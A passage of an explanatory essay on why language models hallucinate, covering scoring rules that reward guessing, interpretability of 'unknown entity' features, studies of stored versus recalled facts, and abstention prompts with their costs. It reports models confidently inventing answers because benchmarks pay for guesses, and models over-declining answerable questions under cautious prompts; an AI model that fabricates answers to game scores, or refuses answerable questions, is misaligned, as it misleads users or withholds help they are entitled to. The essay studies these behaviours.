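A model that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no errors about them. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model would no longer resemble the training texts, whose writers mostly did know, and δ would be large enough to reduce the minimum error rate to zero.

Pre-training works against this escape. If a model gave the accepted strings too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce its penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. So δ should end up small. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, fit this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well afterwards.

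The term "calibration" can be misleading here, because it suggests that a well-calibrated model would indicate what it doesn't know. A pre-trained model does represent its uncertainty, by spreading its probability over many dates. But the program then draws one date and prints it, and the reader doesn't see the other 364. To convey the uncertainty, the model has to produce text unlike the obituaries it learned from.

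### Scoring that pays for guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that several post-training methods reduce hallucination, and their second argument is about why some remains. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best candidate for some date has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy, and it would be even if the chance were only 1%.

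Of ten popular tests that the paper examined, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Adding a special test for hallucination does little to change this as long as the better-known tests reward guessing.

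The proposed cure is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A guess with probability *c* of being right then earns on average

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, a slip; the 2026 version has 3.) The model with the 30% candidate can now expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing and does better to abstain. School exams with negative marking work on the same principle.

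The 2026 version adds an experiment on how a safeguard against false answers affects accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The share of wrong answers is the plain accuracy minus the score that deducts 1 point per error. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, because some of the inconsistent answers had been right. xAI's Grok 4 went from 47% wrong to 15%, and from 49% right to 36%. All four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy.

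So the incentive is real and large. A developer who adopted the safeguard for GPT-5 would remove two-thirds of the errors but lose 7 points of accuracy. The experiment does not show how much of the guessing in today's models this incentive has caused. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by accuracy scores, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but they also have customers who complain about invented facts. The same paper mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, which answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

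### Inevitable for whom?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for every language model a computer can run, there is some set of correct answers the model fails to reproduce, however long it is trained. This widely quoted result appears to rule out any cure for hallucination.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, counting every stage of training as a separate model, and a second list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as anything except what model 0 outputs, the correct answer to question 1 as anything except what model 1 outputs, and so on. A computer can calculate this rule, and every model on the list breaks it at least once. Further training doesn't help, because the further-trained model is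 already on the list. If the rule instead requires the answer to question *k* to differ from the outputs of all models up to *k*, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers based on the models' outputs. Real facts don't depend on what a model outputs. The Tay Bridge fell in 1879, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that gets that date right, along with every other date in a given encyclopedia. The theorem also applies to people if their answers are computable, and it doesn't give an error rate for the questions people actually ask.

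Xu and colleagues' claim that hallucination is "inevitable" depends heavily on how they define it. They allow each question exactly one correct output and count anything else as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that happens to be the correct output. In the strict sense of the word, abstaining is not hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates in this strict sense. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

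The two papers disagree less than their slogans suggest. No system can answer every question correctly, but one that declines some questions can avoid answering any falsely. The remaining practical problem is getting a model to decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that declines too many questions is useless, and one that declines at random is not much better.

### Signs of familiarity inside the network

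To admit that it doesn't know a fact, a model needs some internal sign that the fact is missing. Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea implies that it lacked one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in small open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from an online database and asked the models about them. They labelled an item "known" if a model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they examined the network's activity at the last token of the item's name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call a component a feature when it responds to something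 recognisable.

Across all four categories, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. In the smallest Gemma model, the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". In a further check, the unknown features were active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

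To test whether the features affect the model's behavior or only accompany ignorance, Ferrando and colleagues altered them directly while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown items. Turning up the unknown feature made the smallest Gemma refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case the altered model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, after the unaltered model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

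The features came from the version of the model before post-training, so the signal was already there, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusal. Certain components of the network normally fetch facts about a name by drawing on the activity at that name. The unknown feature works at least partly by making them draw on it less.

Yet the signal does not reliably affect the model's statements about itself. When the researchers asked the yes-or-no question "Are you sure you know the player…?" about unknown names, the model tended to answer yes. Altering the features shifted that answer only slightly. This is discouraging for users who hope to learn what a model knows by asking it, though these were small models from 2024.

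In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked a factual question, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and features for familiar names switched it off. The model named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

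This suggests that when a model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact, the familiarity may be enough to switch off its refusal, and it then fills in a plausible date or title. Subjects the model knows only partly would then be riskier than ones it doesn't know at all. This is a good hypothesis about some hallucinations, but it may not explain the rest, since both teams looked at questions about named people and things.

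### How often current models answer wrongly

Published "hallucination rates" are easy to misread because many leave out either the abstentions or the right answers. The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis' results page for *AA-Omniscience*, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced to penalise wrong guesses. It has 6,000 specialised questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. As with SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus this score.

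In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Claude had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it got about 24% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, the figure for the third most accurate entry, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to at least 14%.

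The table lists Claude, two models from earlier in 2026, and the four models from the SimpleQA experiment, which were all released in 2025. The percentages are shares of all questions, and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the published scores. The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
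|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | AA-Omniscience | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% |

According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered almost the same share of questions correctly. On the rest, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave a wrong answer, while Gemini declined to answer about half the time. The two models therefore had about equally large gaps in what they could recall, but GPT-5.5 was much more likely to fill a gap with a false statement.

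Artificial Analysis measures this with its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right. The rate is roughly 86% for GPT-5.5, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 73% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because it leaves out the questions a model got right, Claude's share of wrong answers across all questions is only about a third of that 73%. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest on the page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declines when it can't give the right answer.

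Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in November 2025, when the best was 4.8 and only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. But the questions are deliberately hard, so the rates overstate how often a model errs in ordinary use. The rates also combine errors about facts the model never stored with errors about facts it stored but failed to produce, and an objection might affect these two kinds of error differently.

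## How often does a model hold the fact it got wrong?

Gaps in stored knowledge explain invented birthdays, but a model can also give a false answer when it holds the facts needed for the right one. *ChatGPT's 'Snow White' Problem*, by Vout, reports that ChatGPT, in its early days, named Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937) as the first feature-length animated film. ChatGPT could also give the release date of *El Apóstol*, an Argentine animated feature from 1917, so comparing the two dates would have ruled out *Snow White*.

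Vout was writing for a company that sells a competing kind of software, but he is right about the films. Far Out's *What was the first-ever animated feature?* also treats *El Apóstol* as the earlier film and calls the *Snow White* answer a common misconception. The misconception probably explains the error. If the training texts often repeated it, "Snow White" would be the most likely continuation of that particular question, even though other training texts gave the date of *El Apóstol*.

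A University of Maryland blog post retells the story and adds that ChatGPT "admitted" *El Apóstol* came first. Vout says only that ChatGPT had information about the film and its date, so the admission may be a loose paraphrase. Even a real admission would show little about what ChatGPT could have recalled without help, because the follow-up question named the right film. Testing whether a model can recall a fact requires asking again without including the answer in the question.

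### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question, none of which contained a hint. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions to give only an answer and with five settings for picking tokens, which ranged from always taking the most probable token to sampling with some randomness.

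When a model got the original question wrong, the researchers labelled the error a semantic illusion if the model answered at least one variant correctly. If it answered none correctly, they labelled the error expressed uncertainty if it responded to at least one variant with "I don't know" or a hedged guess, and confabulation otherwise.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in their memory with false stories without intending to deceive anyone.

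With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the questions these models got wrong were semantic illusions, meaning that at least one other phrasing produced the right answer. Another 36% were confabulations, and 2% were cases of expressed uncertainty.

The researchers then added a fourth instruction: "Give the most likely factual answer. If uncertain, say: I don't know." Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. The drop in confabulations overstates the improvement, because a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to take a question out of that group. A model could state a wrong date under the first three instructions, abstain once under the fourth, and count as uncertain. The result suggests that the models had some sign of trouble on nearly all of these questions, but it doesn't show how often they would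 abstain if a user asked once.

Ten paraphrases were about enough. Labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The labels also mostly stayed the same when the program picked tokens differently. Across these settings, Llama gave an identically worded answer only 34% of the time, but its label stayed the same 85% of the time.

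The 62% applies to a set of questions that the researchers built and filtered for short, unambiguous answers, so it is not an estimate for everything a chat model gets wrong.

### Knowledge or luck?

One right answer among many tries is a lenient standard for saying that a model holds a fact. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A model picking at random among seven plausible answers would do about as well.

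If each try has an independent chance *p* of hitting the right answer by luck, the chance of at least one hit in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 40% for ten tries and 79% for thirty. The true figures are probably lower, because a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so its tries are not independent. The chance of a lucky guess also depends on the question, since a model can easily guess the right ocean but will rarely guess an exact date of birth.

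Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable than the original wording did. This is good evidence that the paraphrases didn't accidentally hint at the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model guessed it.

The confabulation label has the opposite weakness, because testing more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of facts that rewording can't recover. The two labels are better understood as a rough sorting of errors than as a count of what a model has stored.

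The sorting is still useful because it predicts which errors are easier to repair. The researchers tried 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. Those that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the confabulations they detected. These methods also missed roughly a third of each kind, so they corrected an even smaller share of all the errors.

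This result may be circular, because a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording doesn't fix, and methods that reword the question should therefore fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't paraphrase. This is only a partial answer, because the models sometimes get the semantic illusions right anyway, so almost any disturbance should fix a few of them. Rewording the median one would work 13% to 17% of the time, and the average could be higher than the median, so the 30% should be compared with that rather than with zero.

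Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected more confabulations than any other kind, but the share was about 20%, which is surprisingly low for methods meant to supply what is missing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact. Of the 91 papers they reviewed, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rewording the question would have been enough.

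### Losing an answer the model had

A stricter approach is to start with questions that a model answers reliably and test whether it can still get them wrong. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered every question six times, once using the most probable tokens and five times picking tokens with some randomness. The researchers counted an answer as known if the model was right all six times and unknown if it was wrong all six times, and they excluded the rest.

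They then changed the text around the questions that the models had got right all six times. One new prompt included an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, and one example question and answer instead of the original three. The models now got 4% to 12% of these questions wrong, although the change should have been harmless. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now named the Arctic fox, and Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. The share of wrong answers reached 11% to 24% when the researchers put three other questions with false answers before the real question.

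Some of the smaller losses may be ordinary unreliability. A model that gives the right answer nine times in ten has a better than even chance of being right six times in a row. But unreliability would not explain why false answers in the context caused so many more errors than the factual instruction did.

An instruction before the prompt to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" recovered 9% to 51% of the lost answers, depending on the model and the setting. On questions where the model had failed all six times, it produced a right answer in only 1% to 3% of cases. This contrast supports the distinction between ignorance and error. It is weaker evidence that the instruction itself helps, because a nearly identical instruction was part of one of the prompts that had made the models lose answers. Perhaps almost any change in the prompt alters which known facts a model gets wrong.

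The three models also made different mistakes, although they had largely the same knowledge, especially of the TriviaQA questions. Among the facts that any two models shared, their errors overlapped little. If the facts themselves caused the mistakes, for example because a popular misconception competes with the truth, we would expect the models to get the same ones wrong. The *Snow White* example may therefore not be typical.

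Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have the right one. Certainty here is measured, for example by how much probability the model gives to the words of its answer, rather than judged from its tone. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, reported rates of 9% to 43% for these errors. Looking for low certainty, a common way to catch hallucinations, works poorly on them.

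*HACK* also tested the distinction between ignorance and error by adjusting the models' internal activity to steer them towards correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already holds the fact. It removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models could otherwise answer, and less than 8% of those on questions they couldn't.

### Facts that never come out

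Some stored facts may be beyond the reach of rewording. In that case a model could have a fact and still fail Kim and colleagues' test on every variant. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge by asking how well a model ranks possible answers instead of which answer it gives. For each question they collected right and wrong candidates, scored every candidate, and calculated

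K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

An answer's score can come from the model's output, such as the probability the model gives that answer, or from a probe trained to predict from the network's internal activity whether the answer is correct. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output, the model has hidden knowledge in this sense.

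One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so the answer is Volvo, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The researchers' illustration pairs each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking by probability puts the right answer first in three of them, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1.

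The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output. The gap varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never once produced it. The researchers asked each question in only one wording, so a paraphrase might have brought out some of these answers. The rest would look like confabulations from the outside. (A user can't get at them with a probe either, since that takes access to the network's internal activity and a set of questions with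 known answers to train on.)

In the same experiment, the model gave a right answer at least once in 1,000 tries on 44% of the questions, but its single most probable continuation was right on only 21%. If a model has a fact whenever it can produce it once, the probe should have picked out many of those extra right answers. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from the 1,000 raised accuracy only to 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the right answers the probe could not identify may have been lucky guesses. A thousand tries is a far looser standard than thirty paraphrases, and a better probe might find more, but the result is a good reason not to treat one right answer as proof of knowledge.

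The models were also better at judging answers than at producing them. In every setting, the best output-based score came from showing the model a candidate answer and measuring how likely it was to call that answer true. So a model may recognise a fact it would hardly ever produce unprompted, much as ChatGPT could date *El Apóstol* but did not name the film as the answer.

### Do larger models have fewer gaps?

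All these experiments used small models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared 13 models of very different sizes on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, one can ask where Oasis played their first gig or, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

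Google's Gemma 3 family shows the effect of size most clearly, because its models differ mainly in size. The model with 1 billion weights had not stored 85% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion had not stored 23%. The larger the model, the more of its errors involved facts it had stored but could not recall.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much stronger models from 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when such models had to answer directly, without first writing out intermediate steps, they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Even for GPT-5.2, a related model that did somewhat less well, recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors. This suggests that failed recall accounts for a larger share of errors in larger models, and that strong models usually hold the Wikipedia facts they get wrong.

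The definitions make the gap between storing and recalling look larger than it might otherwise. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, both of which provide a lot of helpful text, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that can name the place where Oasis first played but not the band that first played at the Boardwalk fails the recall test. This rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its stored facts even on the questions that followed the order of the article. On the reversed questions, it recalled 74%. When the questions came with four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder than the others, which again suggests that models can recognise facts they fail to produce.

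Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts in the first group and 85% in the second. These results don't show how often a large model has stored facts about people without a page, such as the birthday of a Dundee shopkeeper whose only trace is one obituary.

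Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. This result and the rewording test can both be true, because Calderon and colleagues measured overall performance, which stays the same if a new wording corrects some answers and spoils about as many others. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions the model had already got wrong, where a change could only help. Together, the results suggest that no style of wording is reliably better, even if another wording sometimes happens to work.

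Writing out intermediate steps helped much more. Models designed to work this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions need no chain of deductions, so the extra text probably helps the model recall the fact rather than deduce it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

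## Can instructions given in advance prevent wrong answers?

Strong models have stored most of the Wikipedia facts they get wrong, and even small ones have some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. A user could therefore try to prevent errors by telling the model at the outset to decline questions it can't answer. This instruction can't supply a birthday the model doesn't know, but it might get the model to reply "I don't know" instead of inventing one.

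People have argued about this since 2020. The early dispute was about GPT-3, a model replaced long ago, so it can't show how often today's models err. It is still useful because the prompts were short and readers can see what each change to them did.

### How many bonks are in a quoit?

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, prompted it for answers by putting five sample questions with their answers before his own. All five were sensible questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

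Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or admit ignorance. But he pointed out that his prompt contained no nonsense questions and that other prompts could drastically change GPT-3's behaviour. All five example questions in his prompt get direct answers, so a direct answer is the most likely continuation, whatever the next question is.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with a different prompt. It began by describing a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, then gave two examples of nonsense. He explained that GPT-3 was continuing the text as the AI described in the prompt would, not trying to be right.

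In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti tried this preface on the question about bonks, and GPT-3 answered "yo be real". It gave "yo" a probability of 35.9%, and the second most likely token was "A", the beginning of "A quoit has two bonks", at 17.5%. A program that picked tokens with some randomness would therefore have printed the invented answer fairly often.

Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with more examples, six of them nonsense, and had GPT-3 take the most probable token each time. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. The nonsense question it failed to reject was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which Sabeti thought people would get wrong too.

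One of its mistakes was to reply "yo be real" when he asked how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and about radios, and GPT-3 now explained the hard drive. (The 29 counts this question as a success.)

Sabeti also turned his nonsense examples into sensible questions that used similar words. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including three in a row about rainbows in Hawaii, the last of which was "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" None of the eight are among the 36. Six in eight isn't a typical rate, because Sabeti was trying to make GPT-3 fail and kept rewording his questions after each failure. Still, GPT-3 had evidently picked up some of the vocabulary of his examples along with the idea of nonsense.

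Sabeti's score measures how well GPT-3 sorted the questions, not how well it avoided false statements. GPT-3 passed the question "Who will win the world series in 2055?" by answering that the New York Yankees would. It failed a question about the Gmail password of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, by replying "yo be real". The second reply is surely the better one. The preface allowed only an answer or a rebuke, but such questions need "I don't know".

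### The bridge across Egypt

In 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put similar questions to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it answered 13 October 2017. It also wrote that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter took the answers as evidence that GPT-3 had no concepts. His article does not report any instructions given to GPT-3 before these questions.

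A user called "rictic" replied on the forum LessWrong that GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense when prompted to do so, again with "yo be real" as the reply to nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022), Marcus's co-author, suspected that GPT-3 was actually separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also objected to the phrase because people say such things in response to sensible questions too, when nobody could be expected to know the answer.

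So Davis gave GPT-3 an example of each of three allowed replies. It could answer the question, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it couldn't answer, or say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. As he had predicted, GPT-3 sometimes rejected meaningful but odd questions, such as whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

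Some of GPT-3's distinctions were good, though. It replied that it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but replied "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster. Both questions are unusual, so Davis's suspicion can't fully explain the different replies. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance in a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". The model had the same gaps in its knowledge both times, so the extra permitted reply, with its examples, had turned wrong answers into abstentions. This lost no right answers in that subset, because GPT-3 got even the easy questions wrong when it had to answer them.

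Hofstadter was justified in saying that GPT-3, without a suitable preface, would answer nonsense questions as if they were serious. That is a real fault, because people who ask a question based on a mistake don't announce it first. But it doesn't follow that GPT-3 had no means of telling nonsense from sense, as he concluded. A preface that doesn't mention quoits can't have supplied the means, so GPT-3 must already have had some way of telling them apart.

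This result gives the other side only limited support. The preface changed when GPT-3 answered without changing what it knew. A warning makes the task easier, because once a model has been told that some questions will be nonsense, an odd mixture of words, such as "prime number" next to "President Obama", may be enough of a clue even if the model doesn't understand the question at all.

### Nonsense without a warning

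Developers have since trained some of this caution into their models. Peter Gostev's test BullshitBench measures how much caution the models show. Arena, a company known for ranking chat models by users' votes, has published it. The second version has 100 nonsense questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical terms in a plausible structure, so they are harder to spot than a question about fried eggs. Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem, or accepts the nonsense.

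Among 88 configurations of models released up to early 2026, the rate of clear rejections of nonsense prompts ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Alibaba's best Qwen model reached 78%, xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. DeepSeek V3.2, although very large, reached only 13%. OpenAI's 2024 model, GPT-4o, had reached 12%, while Google's rate fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025.

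Small differences in these figures mean little. Arena reports 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one place and 79% in another, the judges agree on only about 80% of replies, and one judge is also the top-ranked model. None of this plausibly explains the 43-point gap between Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's. Arena suggests that companies' training choices explain it, since neither model size nor longer reasoning reliably does.

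A more serious limitation is that every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The test shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects most disguised nonsense, but it can't show how often the model also rejects good questions that sound odd, such as Sabeti's question about rainbows in Hawaii.

Rejecting nonsense is also a different skill from admitting ignorance about something real. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chat models what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. The question makes sense, so being able to spot incoherent questions doesn't help a model with it.

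Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested this second skill with 3,000 questions. These concern invented people and things, events after the end of a model's training data, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document that comes with the question. Two of the three parts of their score are

restraint = 1 − (*R* + *W*)/*n*

resistance to hallucination = 1 − *W*/*n*

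where *n* is the number of replies, *R* is the number of right answers given without any qualification and *W* the number of wrong ones. The third part measures calibration. The 14 models they compared scored between 0.31 and 0.81 overall, although nearly all of them could find information in a document when it was there. Here too, a model that declined every question would get full marks on both formulas. That is reasonable for invented people but less so for obscure facts, which some models will know.

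### Permission to abstain and what it costs

An instruction to abstain may also make a model decline questions it can answer, so a test of the instruction has to include such questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items, some of which they should have declined. With only an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no wrong answers to the items they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. That 10% is only a handful of questions, so another set would probably give a different figure.

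*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a much larger loss of correct answers. Three models answered true-or-false questions, then answered the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option. They chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. If their other answers stayed the same, "Unknown" replaced about 15 wrong answers and 20 right ones in every 100 questions.

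The paper's next experiment suggests that not all of this was caution. Replacing "Unknown" with random, unrelated words had a similar effect. A model that picks an irrelevant word as often as it picks "Unknown" can hardly be reporting on its own knowledge, so it seems to choose the extra option for some other reason. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine. The models already got 83% to 99% of those right, so they had less reason to abstain. Format alone doesn't explain the effect, because most models abstained about as often when the true-or-false questions were put into multiple-choice form.

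The fullest test is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first answered them without an option to abstain. It then answered them again with a fifth option for abstaining and a strong warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option.

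| GPT-4o on 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Warning and a fifth option | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Abstaining equally often, but at random | 27.6% | 15.8% | 56.6% |

The last row, calculated from the first two, shows that GPT-4o's abstentions were only slightly better than abstaining at random at the same rate. The warning reduced wrong answers by 22.9 percentage points and right answers by 33.7. Among the questions GPT-4o did answer, accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

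Whether the trade was worth making depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, the warning pays off when the errors it prevents outweigh the right answers it destroys:

22.9 × *L* > 33.7, so *L* > 1.47

When someone is checking a drug dose, the harm of a wrong answer is more than one and a half times the benefit of a right one, but this isn't true in a pub quiz.

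Other models responded to the same warning very differently. Kumaran and colleagues analysed four models, whose abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. A user can't assume that a cautious instruction written for one model will have the same effect on another.

### Naming the price of an error

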